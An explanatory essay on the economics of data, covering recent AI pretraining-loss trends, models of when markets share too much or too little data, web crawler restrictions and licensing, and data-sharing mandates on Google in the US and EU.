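Language model training runs are the largest learning experiments now under way, and OpenAI released its own measurements in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. He proposed the measure as a basis for common safety standards.

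Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains log-perplexity, also called the loss, with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, including "chocolate". The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model assigns to the actual tokens (words or parts of words) in the test text, and lower is better.

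OpenAI measured its models' loss on code from its own software. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means a probability of 47%.

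In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little.

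OpenAI's models were not near the floor for predicting code at the end of 2025, though someone looking at this curve then could reasonably have concluded that they were. The recent pace can't last, because a loss of 0.76 that fell by 0.156 a year would reach zero, or perfect prediction, in less than five years. Some details of any program are arbitrary, so the floor must be above zero, but its exact level can't be determined from these data.

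They also can't be used to measure the returns to data. OpenAI's chart plots loss against the date of each model, though Raschka would have preferred to see it plotted against the computing power used in training. Estimating β would also require the amount of training data for each model. As a rough check, if loss on code followed the 2017 curve for predicting words, with its exponent of 0.066, data alone would have had to grow about 16-fold to reduce the loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76. Most of the fall came within a few months of 2026, so a sudden increase in data is unlikely to explain all of it.

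In the forum post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. The post argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power that had built up in the meantime. gw presents this as the default explanation, not as established fact. If it is right, the break in the curve mostly reflects methods and computing power, though some of the research may have concerned data.

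Measurement problems could explain part of the graph's shape. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict and the loss per token rises, which would hide some real progress in the flat years. Mowshowitz raises the tokenizer concern and reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. The test set is also made up of code, so a developer who put more code into the training mix could lower the loss without having more data overall.

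Even a perfect measure of loss would not give us η. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. If productivity depended only on error, o3 would have been no more useful than GPT-4o. Much of the difference in scores came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published the loss curve of Anthropic's models in reply to Pachocki. Kaplan considers loss a good way to forecast a model's strength after the first stage of training, but stresses that it does not capture the effect of the second.

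A smaller experiment, reported by Patel and Han (2026) in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separates the effect of data from that of methods. They collected a published recipe for building a model and a public body of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text reduced the computing needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were almost independent, so together they reduced it by a factor of about 44.

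"Data" here means something different from D in the Jones–Tonetti formula, so this is weaker evidence of high returns to data than it sounds. The 2019 text contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 text was much larger, and software had filtered it by predicting which passages would improve a model. By a common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, Patel and Han's largest runs would have used about 6 billion tokens, fewer than even the 2019 collection contained, so the gain must have come mainly from better text rather than more of it.

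In Jones and Tonetti's terms, a filtering method is an idea, so part of the 12-fold gain is a return to ideas. Once somebody publishes a filter, any number of developers can use it, including on text they refuse to share.

Patel and Han warn that the result may not hold for the largest models. A small model has limited capacity, so its developer must choose the text carefully, whereas a large one may do best with everything that is even slightly useful. Filtering hard also leaves less text, and repeating it dozens of times works worse than using a larger collection of lower average quality. They think better recipes helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which their small runs couldn't measure. They also didn't test whether text written by models can replace text written by people. If it can't, they expect the main source of progress in the first stage of training to stall,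 because the internet's supply of text is limited and a developer can improve a fixed collection only so far.

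## When markets share too much data

A firm gains from predicting better, but other people may lose. A hospital that recognises cancer earlier helps its patients, but a shop that predicts how much a customer would pay for a coat can charge her more. Jones and Tonetti worry mainly about firms hoarding data, though in their model firms oversell it when they have little to fear from rivals. Other economists think overselling is common, because the people who lose from a sale of data often have no part in the sale.

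### When the market shares the right amount

Farboodi and Veldkamp prove that the steady state of their model, in which firms' stocks of knowledge no longer change, is efficient. A planner would choose the same capital and the same trade in data as the firms do. This holds even though data is partly nonrival, returns rise while data is scarce, and firms get data only as a by-product of sales, any of which might make a market inefficient.

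A bakery adds ovens until the rent on the last one equals the value of the bread it bakes plus the value of the data from selling that bread. Under four assumptions, the planner would choose the same number of ovens by the same calculation.

- Firms take prices as given. Firms with power over their prices, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, value data at less than it is worth to society.
- The price of a loaf equals what the last loaf is worth to a customer, so a bakery that improves its bread receives the social value of the improvement.
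- Nobody outside a sale gains or loses from it. Customers don't mind what firms know about them, and one firm's better forecast doesn't make another firm's products worse.
- The planner faces the same limits as the firms. It can get data only by producing goods, and a firm that passes on data loses the fraction ι of it.

Whether the model has any hoarding depends on what ι represents. If ι represents transaction costs, the loss is real and the planner should count it. But if it represents customers lost to a rival, a planner would ignore it and want firms to share more than they do, as in Jones and Tonetti's model. The efficiency result assumes that the seller's loss is also a loss to society, so it doesn't refute the argument about hoarding.

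### Business stealing

Farboodi and Veldkamp then drop the assumption that firms' forecasts don't harm one another. Suppose shoe shops use browsing records to work out who is about to buy shoes. The shop whose advertisement arrives first wins the sale, but people buy no more shoes than before. The model represents this with a number b between 0 and 1:

quality of a firm's product = Ā − (its own squared error − b × the average squared error of all firms)

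Better forecasts by other firms reduce the average error, and so reduce the value of this firm's product. (The accepted version of the paper prints the b term with the opposite sign, which contradicts its own result for b = 1. This is the form in Farboodi and Veldkamp's 2024 draft.)

The table shows what happens when the squared error falls from 9% to 4%, as it did for US firms between 2003 and 2013.

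| b | Gain in quality if one firm improves alone | Gain for each firm if all improve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 |

With so many firms, no single firm noticeably changes the average, so its own gain doesn't depend on b. Firms therefore have no reason to consider b when they decide how much data to collect or buy. At b = 1, their efforts cancel out and average quality stays at Ā, however much data they have.

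Firms still pay for data in that case. In the earlier example, a bakery took 5 cents off a loaf in return for the data. If firms are all the same size, the data is worth only 1 − b times as much to society as to the bakery. At b = 0.4 that is 3 cents, so the last loaf costs society 2 cents more than it is worth. At b = 1 the data is worth nothing to society, and the whole 5 cents is wasted.

The 2024 draft concludes that firms invest too much in capital and trade too much data. The accepted version instead concludes that they invest too much in capital and produce too much data, though its introduction still mentions excessive trade. The narrower claim about production is safer because baking bread to get records uses ovens, while copying a record that has no social value from one firm to another wastes very little.

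### When one person's data predicts another's

People can also impose losses on one another by selling data. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a platform that buys personal data to predict something about each user, such as health or tastes. If two users are alike, one user's data improves the prediction for both, and the platform doesn't have to pay the second user for what it learns about them from the first.

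Suppose a company wants to predict the health of two sisters, Ana and Beth. Knowing everything about either sister's health is worth $100 to the company, but that sister would lose $160. Partial knowledge scales both amounts in proportion to how much it reduces the company's squared error. The correlation between the sisters' health is about 0.89, so knowing one sister's health exactly would explain 80% of the variation in the other's.

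Health records are imperfect, and in this example Ana's record gives the company 50% of complete knowledge about her. It also gives 80% of that, or 40%, about Beth. If the company already knows a fraction L about a person from other people's data, her own record adds:

(1 − L)² / (2 − L)

With L = 0 this is 50%. With L = 0.4 it is 0.36/1.6, or 22.5%.

| | Only Ana sells | Both sell |
|---|---|---|
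| Company's knowledge of Ana | 50% | 62.5% |
| Company's knowledge of Beth | 40% | 62.5% |
| Ana's loss of privacy | $80 | $100 |
| Beth's loss of privacy | $64 | $100 |
| Value of the knowledge to the company | $90 | $125 |
| Lowest price Ana would accept | $80 | $36 |

The company offers each sister $36. If Ana expects Beth to sell, she expects to lose $64 of privacy whether or not she sells too. Selling would take away only another $36 of privacy, which the payment covers. Beth reasons the same way, so both sell. Each sister ends up $64 worse off after the payment, while the company makes $53, so the three together lose $75.

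At $36, the sisters could also both refuse, since each would be right to refuse if she expected the other to. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the company gets the outcome it prefers. Even if the sisters agree to refuse, the company can break the pact by offering Ana slightly more than $80, which is worth taking even if Beth never sells. The company still makes nearly $10, and Beth loses $64 even though she sold nothing.

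With more people, the price falls much further. If 100 people had exactly the same health risk, each would accept 1.6 cents for their record, even though the sales together would cost each person about $158 in lost privacy.

This kind of harm occurs only when people value their privacy more than the platform values their information, and when their data resembles other people's. If each sister valued her privacy at less than $100, sharing would raise total welfare, though the company would still gain at the sisters' expense. If each valued it at more than about $278, the company couldn't afford the data.

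Even a slight correlation between people's data can make a data market harmful. Acemoglu and colleagues consider two groups of ten people. Members of the first group value their privacy at 0.9 times what their information is worth to the platform. If members of the second group value theirs at five times what it is worth to the platform, the paper's formulas imply that the market does more harm than good once the correlation between the groups exceeds about 0.06. At that level, one person's characteristics explain less than half a percent of the variation in another's, but each member of the second group loses a little privacy through each of the ten sellers in the first.

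Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem. People who mind being predictable may join different platforms to escape one another's data, and then everyone loses the benefits of a single large network. Closing the data market helps if its total effect is negative. A tax set separately for each person would work better, but no government knows enough to set it, and a uniform tax can stop useful sales along with harmful ones.

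Acemoglu and colleagues propose a trusted mediator that alters records before passing them on. It could remove from Ana's record everything that helps to predict Beth. The company would then have to pay each sister $100, her whole loss, for knowledge it values at $62.50, so it would buy nothing. But the mediator needs Beth's record to do this, so she has to hand over data she refuses to sell.

### What this does to the case for consumer ownership

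In Jones and Tonetti's model, consumers who own their data share 49% of it, against the planner's 56%. Each consumer bears the whole privacy cost of her own sales. Suppose instead that the total cost is the same but she bears only a fraction s of it, and people who resemble her bear the rest. She then stops selling at:

x̃ = √(0.239/s)

The 0.239 comes from the baseline values in the earlier formula for consumers.

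| Part of the privacy cost that falls on others | Fraction consumers sell |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| 25% | 56% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 76% or more | 100% |

Consumer ownership works better when a small share of the privacy cost of selling data falls on other people, because consumers then sell more, which offsets the low prices that firms offer. At a share of 25%, the two effects cancel out. When most of the cost falls on others, consumers sell all their data, and welfare is about 3% below the planner's, compared with a 7.5% loss under firm ownership at the baseline. Firm ownership could do better than consumer ownership if people cared much more about privacy. At κ̃ = 0.99, the highest privacy weight that Jones and Tonetti test, selling everything would lower welfare by about 31%, though consumers would do so only if more than 95% of the cost fell on others.

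The argument for consumer ownership still holds when data externalities are moderate, but it no longer shows that individual control protects privacy. Beth's right to refuse doesn't stop Ana from selling. If the sisters could sell only as a pair, no sale would happen, because they would ask for at least $200 and the company would gain only $125. Two sisters could easily coordinate like this, but it would be very hard for a million strangers with similar habits.

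Low prices for data are also poor evidence that people don't care about privacy. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) offers another explanation for why the students would share friends' email addresses for a pizza, which is that people ask for little when other people's data already reveals most of what theirs would. Farboodi and Veldkamp's 2022 review describes similar behaviour among users of the payment app Alipay. Those who said they worried about sharing data authorised about as much sharing as those who didn't. The externality could explain this, but so could habit or inattention.

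### Charging each buyer a different price

Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out price discrimination, charging different customers different prices for the same thing. Suppose an app maker with no running costs has two customers. At price p, one buys 10 − p units and the other buys 6 − p.

| | Prices | Units bought | Customers' gain | Profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price for both | 4 | 6 and 2 | 20 | 32 | 52 |
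| Personal prices | 5 and 3 | 5 and 3 | 17 | 34 | 51 |

Data that reveals each customer's demand raises the maker's profit by 2 and leaves the customers worse off by 3. Total surplus falls by 1 because the maker still sells eight units, but fewer go to the customer who values them more. The less eager customer gains less than the other loses.

Personal prices can also help some people without hurting anyone. If the second customer bought only 3 − p units, the maker's best single price would be 5, and she would buy nothing. With personal prices she pays 1.50 and buys 1.5 units, while the first customer still pays 5. Price discrimination helps when it brings in people whom a single price would have kept out. When everyone would have bought anyway and demand is a straight line, as it is here, it lowers the total gain to the maker and customers.

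Bergemann and colleagues add that customers may not know how much a product is worth to them. In their model, a data company collects information from every shopper and passes it both to the seller and to the other shoppers, who use it like product recommendations. Let G be the share of the variation in shoppers' willingness to pay that the pooled data explains, and G₀ the share that a shopper's own information explains. Compared with no sharing, the average gains are:

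shopper's gain = ½(G − G₀) − ⅜G

seller's gain = ¼G

The first part of the shopper's net gain is the benefit of buying more sensibly, and the second is her loss from personalized prices. The table uses G = 0.8.

| What the shopper's own information explains (G₀) | Shopper's gain | Seller's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | −0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

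A shopper gains from pooling only if she started with less than a quarter of the information in the pooled data, while the total rises if she started with less than three-quarters. Pooling is therefore more likely to help buyers of an unfamiliar medical device than buyers of milk.

The data company can profit from a trade that lowers the total, because it has to pay a shopper only ⅜ of what her data adds to everyone else's. If the other shoppers' data already explains 0.79 of the 0.80, hers adds only 0.01 and she receives 0.00375, an eightieth of her loss in the bottom row.

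The same model can also produce too little trade. Suppose five patients have unrelated needs for a treatment but all misjudge its risks by the same amount. A patient learns nothing about her own needs from the others' reports alone, but she can compare them with hers to work out the shared mistake and correct for it. If each patient's own information explains 10% of the variation in needs and the pooled reports explain 80%, sharing is worth 0.25 per patient. But the company would have to pay each patient 0.30 and could charge the seller only 0.20, so it doesn't collect the data.

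The data company sometimes protects shoppers' privacy out of self-interest. Bergemann and colleagues find that when shoppers are alike, the company removes their identities whenever sharing them would lower total surplus. The seller then learns only average demand and charges everyone the same price. The company benefits because one anonymous record barely changes that average, so shoppers will sell theirs for almost nothing. If shoppers fall into recognisable groups, such as residents of different cities, the seller may still charge the groups different prices.

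Asriyan and Kohlhas build the same conflict into a model of the US economy. Better information helps firms choose what and how much to produce, but it also helps them price discriminate, so the return on information to the firm differs from the return to society.

### Refusing insurance

Insurance works by sharing a risk that nobody can predict, so data that predicts the risk can destroy insurance. Suppose one person in ten will need treatment costing $20,000, and everyone earns $50,000. If nobody knows who will fall ill, each person can insure for $2,000 and keep $48,000. If insurers can use data to identify who will fall ill, they will refuse to cover her or charge her the full $20,000. She keeps $30,000, and the other nine keep $50,000 each.

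Average income is the same in both cases, but before anyone had the data, people would prefer the insurance. With the logarithmic utility that Jones and Tonetti use, losing the insurance is as bad for each person as losing about $490, or 1% of income.

Each insurer still wants the data, because the first to get it can offer the nine healthy people a lower price and leave the sick person to its competitors. Consumer ownership of the data doesn't prevent this business stealing either. The healthy will show their records to get a discount, and the one person who refuses reveals that she is sick.

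Data about illness can also do good. A doctor may be able to use it to prevent the illness. If people know their own risks and insurers don't, the sick buy more insurance and push up its price for everyone. The loss in the example comes from using the data to set premiums, and a law could forbid that use while letting doctors have the records.

### Too little or too much

The conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different uses of data and harm to different people. An owner sells data when the price exceeds the owner's loss from sharing it. Whether that leads to too much or too little sharing depends on which gains and losses to others the owner ignores, and whether the owner's own loss is also a loss to society.

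| Use of the data | What the owner gets wrong | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors make better products | Counts lost customers, whom a competitor gains | Too little |
| Firms that fear no competitor sell customers' records | Ignores customers' privacy | Too much |
| Firms win customers from one another | Ignores other firms' losses | Too much |
| A company predicts people who resemble the seller | Ignores those people's privacy | Too much |
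| People learn from others' experience | Ignores what they gain | Too little |

The same dataset can be shared too little for one use and too much for another. Hospitals that train diagnostic programs probably share too few photographs of moles, but a life insurer could use the same photographs to reject applicants. A rule that eases or restricts all sharing will therefore be wrong for one of these uses. Rules about particular uses fit the problem better, although they are harder to enforce once many firms hold copies.

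Researchers don't yet know how large most of these effects are. Farboodi and Veldkamp, for example, don't estimate b. Several observations would help tell the cases apart.

- **Sales across a whole market.** If better data raises total sales or customer satisfaction, firms are probably making better products. If one firm's gains match the others' losses, b is close to 1. An experiment that gives data to a few firms can't distinguish these cases, because a single firm gains the same amount whatever b is.
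- **The price people accept after others have sold.** If people ask for less where more of their neighbours or relatives have already shared data, one person's sale is lowering the value of another's refusal. A low price alone could mean that people simply don't mind.
- **Whom owners refuse.** A firm that sells records to distant companies but refuses its competitors at any plausible price probably fears losing customers to them. If it sells to competitors too, the more likely problem is the privacy of the people in the records.
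- **The number of buyers under personal prices.** An increase suggests that lower prices are reaching people whom a single price kept out. If the same people buy the same amount in total at more varied prices, the seller is probably gaining at their expense.
- **What insurers do with health records.** If customers get earlier treatment, the records are doing some good. If only the premiums change, the records are mostly moving money from the sick to the healthy.

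## Closed data and compulsory sharing in AI markets

Enclosure means closing data that used to be open, whether by contract, law or technology. Hoarding usually concerns data that was never open. A carmaker that keeps its cars' camera recordings to itself may be hoarding them. A newspaper that let any program copy its articles until 2023, then blocked programs that collect text for AI training, has enclosed its articles. Enclosure can be good or bad, but hoarding is harmful by definition, because it means withholding more data than would be best for society.

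The term "enclosure" for closed data comes from the fencing of common land in England. One argument for fencing was that villagers overgrazed open pasture. This argument doesn't apply to data, because any number of developers can use the same data without depleting it. Defenders of enclosing data have to argue instead that people would produce less of it if everyone could use it for free.

### How much of the web has closed to AI developers

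AI developers gather much of their training text with crawlers, programs that visit web pages and save copies. A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to list which crawlers should stay out of which parts of the site. The file has no legal force, though the major search engines respect it.

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, measured how these requests changed. From three public collections of web text that developers use for training (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma), they selected the nearly 4,000 sites that supplied the most text and a random sample of 10,000 others. They used archived web pages to recover each site's robots.txt file and terms of service for each month from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted text as restricted if its site completely barred the crawlers of at least one of seven organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Common Crawl,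 a non-profit that publishes copies of the web.

| Text | Restricted in 2023 | Restricted in April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All three collections | about 1% | 5–7% |
| The largest sites | under 3% | 20–33% |
| News sites among the largest | 3% | nearly 45% |

These figures overstate how much text was closed to a typical developer, because they count a site as closed if it blocked even one crawler. Among the largest sites in C4, those that blocked OpenAI supplied 25.9% of the text. The share was 13.3% for Anthropic, 4.1% for Meta and 1.0% for Google's search crawler. Most sites have good reason not to block the search crawler, since they would lose the visitors that Google sends them.

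Terms of service restricted the use of more text, about 45% of C4. Longpre and colleagues note that most crawlers ignore these terms, although site owners might be able to enforce them in court.

Developers who already have copies of a site's text, for example in the 2019 dataset C4, can keep using them after the site restricts access. Enclosure therefore mainly affects text written after sites closed.

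Later counts cover websites instead of text. In August and September 2025, 10.6% of the million most popular sites and 25.2% of the thousand most popular completely blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025). Fewer sites blocked crawlers that fetch a page to answer a user's question, with about 6% blocking Perplexity's. The share of pages closed to Google's search crawler barely changed between 2023 and 2025.

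The 2024 and 2025 studies used different units, so they can't show whether blocking has sped up. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that reputable news sites were still adding to the lists of crawlers they block in May 2025. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), a study of startups' websites, cites earlier work that found a surge of blocking on popular sites followed by slower growth, and a small but rising number of sites that invite AI crawlers. It also cites evidence that some kinds of crawler obey robots.txt much less than others. Sites can respond by refusing to send pages to a crawler, which is harder to get around than a request in robots.txt.

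Under the Jones–Tonetti formula, moderate enclosure would lower output only slightly, because the last data shared add the least. In the 100-firm example, starting from full sharing, closing a quarter of all shared data would lower output per person by about 1.8%. But the formula treats all data as alike, and news sites have closed far more than company websites and online shops. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, data is most valuable where a firm knows little, and a developer with an old copy of the web knows least about recent events. Longpre and colleagues warn that the restrictions will make training text less varied and less fresh, for academic researchers as well as companies.

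### Exclusive and non-exclusive licences

A site that has closed its pages to AI developers can still sell them access. Under a non-exclusive licence, it can sell the same text to every developer willing to pay. Reddit, for example, licensed its users' posts to both Google and OpenAI in 2024. An exclusive licence prevents this reuse by limiting the text to one developer, even though supplying it to others would cost nothing more.

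Outsiders often can't tell whether a site's licensing agreement is exclusive. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* reports that some news outlets block all the popular AI crawlers except one, which they allow because of a licensing agreement. Such an outlet may have promised exclusivity, or it may be waiting for other offers.

Even a non-exclusive licence can keep out small developers if its price is a flat fee. A fee of $10 million a year costs one cent per user for a developer with a billion users and $10 per user for a developer with a million. Charging by the page doesn't solve this, because a small developer that needs the same pages as a large one would pay the same total. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, began testing a service in July 2025 that lets a site charge crawlers for each page they fetch. A royalty on the sales of the finished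 model would rise with the developer's size, but the site would have to check those sales.

Bargaining also takes time and money. If 50 developers each negotiate with 1,000 sites, they need 50,000 contracts, but only 1,050 if everyone deals with one intermediary, like the data reseller in Jones and Tonetti's model. A small site may have too little to sell to justify a separate negotiation, so its owner has to either give the text away or close it.

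Publishers can also close their data selectively. Cloudflare has introduced a line for robots.txt files that lets them state separate preferences for search, use in AI answers and AI training. A publisher can use it to allow search but ask developers not to train on its articles, although the line is only a request.

### The case for enclosure

The Jones–Tonetti and Farboodi–Veldkamp models both treat data as a free by-product of sales, which is reasonable for search logs. But reporting news, labelling medical images and writing test questions all cost money, and the people who pay for this work need some way to recover the cost.

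Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *No Last Mile*, argue that AI will go on needing paid human work of this kind. In their model, workers produce evaluations, corrections and expert judgments, which build up a stock of AI capability. The stock wears out as tasks, standards and software change. In the long run, the share of all labour that goes into maintaining it is:

share = γδ / (γδ + (1 − α)(r + δ))

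Here γ is the percentage rise in output from a 1% rise in capability, δ is the fraction of the stock lost each year, r is the interest rate, and 1 − α is the exponent on labour in production. For example, γ = 0.05, δ = 0.3, r = 0.05 and 1 − α = 2/3 give a share of 6%. Ansari and colleagues calibrate the share at 5 to 7%. It is zero only if capability never wears out or adds nothing to output.

The result supports the premise that useful data will keep costing money. It doesn't show that free reuse would reduce the supply of data, because workers in the model earn the full value of what they produce. Ansari and colleagues warn, however, that a company may invest too little when others share the benefits.

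A numerical example shows the gains and losses from enclosure. Suppose a publisher can produce a year of specialist reporting for $90 million. Ten AI developers could train on it, and it is worth $40 million to each of three and $10 million to each of the other seven. One developer would pay $130 million to be the only user, mostly because it would win customers from the rest. Suppose also that the publisher has no other income from the reporting, and that when customers switch developers, money only moves from one developer to another.

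| Arrangement | Developers using it | Publisher's income | Gain to society, if it costs $90m to produce | Gain to society, if it is a free by-product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to all | 10, if it exists | 0 | 0, because nobody produces it | $190m |
| Licence at $10m | 10 | $100m | $100m | $190m |
| Licence at $40m | 3 | $120m | $30m | $120m |
| Exclusive licence | 1 | $130m | −$50m | $40m |

If the data is a by-product, free access is as good as any other arrangement. If the data is costly to produce, nobody will produce it under free access, so the publisher needs some power to exclude. But the publisher earns most from an exclusive licence, which is the worst arrangement for society. If only exclusive licences were banned, the publisher would charge $40 million, and society would gain $30 million instead of losing $50 million. The best result would come from charging each developer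 what the reporting is worth to that developer. All ten would then use the reporting, and the publisher would earn $190 million.

Real publishers also earn money from readers and advertisers, so free reuse would probably shrink the supply of reporting without ending it. Some shrinkage can be worth accepting. In the 100-firm example, raising the shared fraction from 13% to the planner's 56% gives each firm about four times as much data for each unit it sells, so firms would end up with less data only if the change cut data production by more than three-quarters. Such a fall seems very unlikely for sales records, but it is easier to imagine for a specialist news site whose readers could get the same facts from a chatbot. Those readers would also lose the site's articles.

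### What a sharing mandate does to innovation

A firm that must share its data may also try less hard to improve the product that generates it. Krämer and Shekhar (2025), in *Regulating Digital Platform Ecosystems Through Data Sharing and Data Siloing*, study a company that dominates one market and uses its data in another, as Google did when it used search data to build a better map service. They compare data sharing, which requires the company to give rivals in the second market the data it uses there, with data siloing, which bars the company from using data from the first market in the second.

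In their model, both policies reduce the dominant company's effort to innovate. Fewer people then use its main service, which leaves less data to share. Sharing also makes rivals in the second market more efficient and leads them to innovate more. Siloing helps those rivals only when little data is shared. When a lot is shared, siloing harms them, because they can't receive data that the company can't carry into the second market.

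Krämer and Shekhar conclude that the best policy is extensive sharing with no siloing, and that strict siloing with a little sharing can be worse than no regulation. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest platforms, requires both siloing and sharing. Platforms may combine personal data across their services only if users consent, and search engines must share data with rivals. Krämer and Shekhar's conclusion is theoretical, and they do not estimate how much effort a real company would withdraw.

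The Toulouse School of Economics article *Should tech giants be forced to share data?* explains that paying a company for the data it must share encourages it to lower its prices and collect more, because each extra customer brings in data it can sell. The article adds that collecting more data may harm privacy. A price that covers only the cost of copying doesn't encourage the company to collect more. The price in a sharing mandate therefore involves the same trade-off as the publisher's licence, since a higher price rewards collecting more data but spreads the existing data less widely.

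### Google's search data in the United States

In August 2024, US District Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying device makers such as Apple to make it their default. In September 2025 he declined to break up the company but ordered it to share data with competitors (Fortune, 2025). The data consists of parts of Google's search index (its catalogue of web pages) and records of how users interact with results, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules Google must ‘unwind’ exclusive contracts*. Only "qualified" competitors can receive it, and the judgment sets the price at the marginal cost of supplying it. Google must also supply these competitors with search results and advertisements. A technical committee will set the privacy protections (MediaPost, *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*).

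Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the judge to suspend the data sharing during the appeal. It argued that it would have to disclose valuable data "irreversibly", according to MediaPost's *Google Presses Judge To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*. Nonrivalry strengthens this argument, because a court that reversed itself could order the return of a factory but could never be sure that a competitor had deleted every copy of a dataset or removed what its programs had learned from it. Public Knowledge (2026), an advocacy group for an open internet, defended the order and stressed its importance for AI.

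Judge Mehta refused Google's request for a stay on 7 May 2026. Sharing was still months away, he reasoned, so nobody yet had a "concrete point of reference" for the harm, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). Google may ask again. The government has also appealed, and wants the court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, as MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports. Both sides asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

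The order covers two kinds of data. Click records are a by-product of search, as data are of economic activity in both models, so sharing them cheaply should do little to discourage Google from collecting them. An index is closer to the publisher's reporting, because Google has to spend money to find, copy and sort the pages. Selling the index at the cost of copying it gives competitors less reason to build their own and Google less reason to improve its own. A single transfer would limit that harm but would help competitors only for a while.

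In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, the benefit of a one-off data transfer fades quickly. Suppose a transfer raised a competitor's stock of knowledge, Ω, to 500. With the drift from their US calibration and no further data, Ω would fall to 221 after one year, 144 after two and 108 after three. Search probably changes faster than the calibrated drift, so a court that wants a lasting effect on competition needs to require regular updates.

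### Google's search data in Europe

Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act requires Google to share anonymised search data with other search engines on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The data covers what people search for, how Google ranks the results, and which results people see and click. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, chatbots that can search the web also qualify to receive it. The Commission spelled out Google's duties in a binding decision of 16 July 2026. Its stated aim in *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) is to give other search engines data that only Google can collect at scale.

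The decision requires Google to share the same data it uses to improve its own search engine, according to SCL's *European Commission provides binding guidance to Google under DSA*. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that the price depends on Google's cost of sharing the data, not on the data's value. It also reports that Google's own anonymisation method had removed almost every rare search.

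The forecasting model predicts that a smaller search engine would gain most from data on rare searches. It already has records of thousands of weather searches, so Google's would add very little, but it may have no record of anyone searching for a particular spare part. Rare searches are also the most likely to identify a person, such as a search that combines an unusual illness with the name of a village. The Commission addresses this risk with several layers of anonymisation, along with contracts and audits that limit what recipients may do with the data.

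Google appealed the decision in September 2026, arguing that it would have to share private search histories "without sufficient anonymization" (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). Nick Fox, a senior Google executive, adds that hackers could access search data that leaves the company's data centres. Google has a commercial interest in this argument, but each additional copy gives thieves another target. Google has asked the court to suspend the order, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). Unless the court does so, Google must start sharing by January 2027. A company that breaks the Digital Markets Act risks a fine of up to 10% of its yearly worldwide revenue.

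Jones and Tonetti's model supports a mandate like this. It predicts that a firm will share too little data if it fears its competitors, and Google's loss of customers to a competitor would not be a loss to society. Farboodi and Veldkamp's basic model gives no reason for a mandate because its market is already efficient. However, it assumes that firms take prices as given, and a firm with about 90% of the search market doesn't. Neither model includes one dominant firm facing many small ones, so neither can predict how large the gain from a mandate would be.

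### The EU Data Act

The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers data from connected products such as cars, tractors and household appliances. Users can get the data their product generates free of charge, and can have the company that holds the data send it to another company. The holder may charge the recipient reasonable compensation, but if the recipient is a small or medium-sized business, the charge can't exceed the cost of providing the data.

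Two exceptions rule out much of the reuse that Jones and Tonetti have in mind. The recipient may not use the data to develop a competing product, and platforms designated as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act may not receive it. A Tesla driver could therefore have her car's data sent to an insurer or a repair shop, but not to Waymo, which belongs to Alphabet, a gatekeeper. Another carmaker couldn't use the data to build a rival car. The law protects manufacturers' incentive to put sensors in their products, but it gives up the gain from letting carmakers learn from one another's customers.

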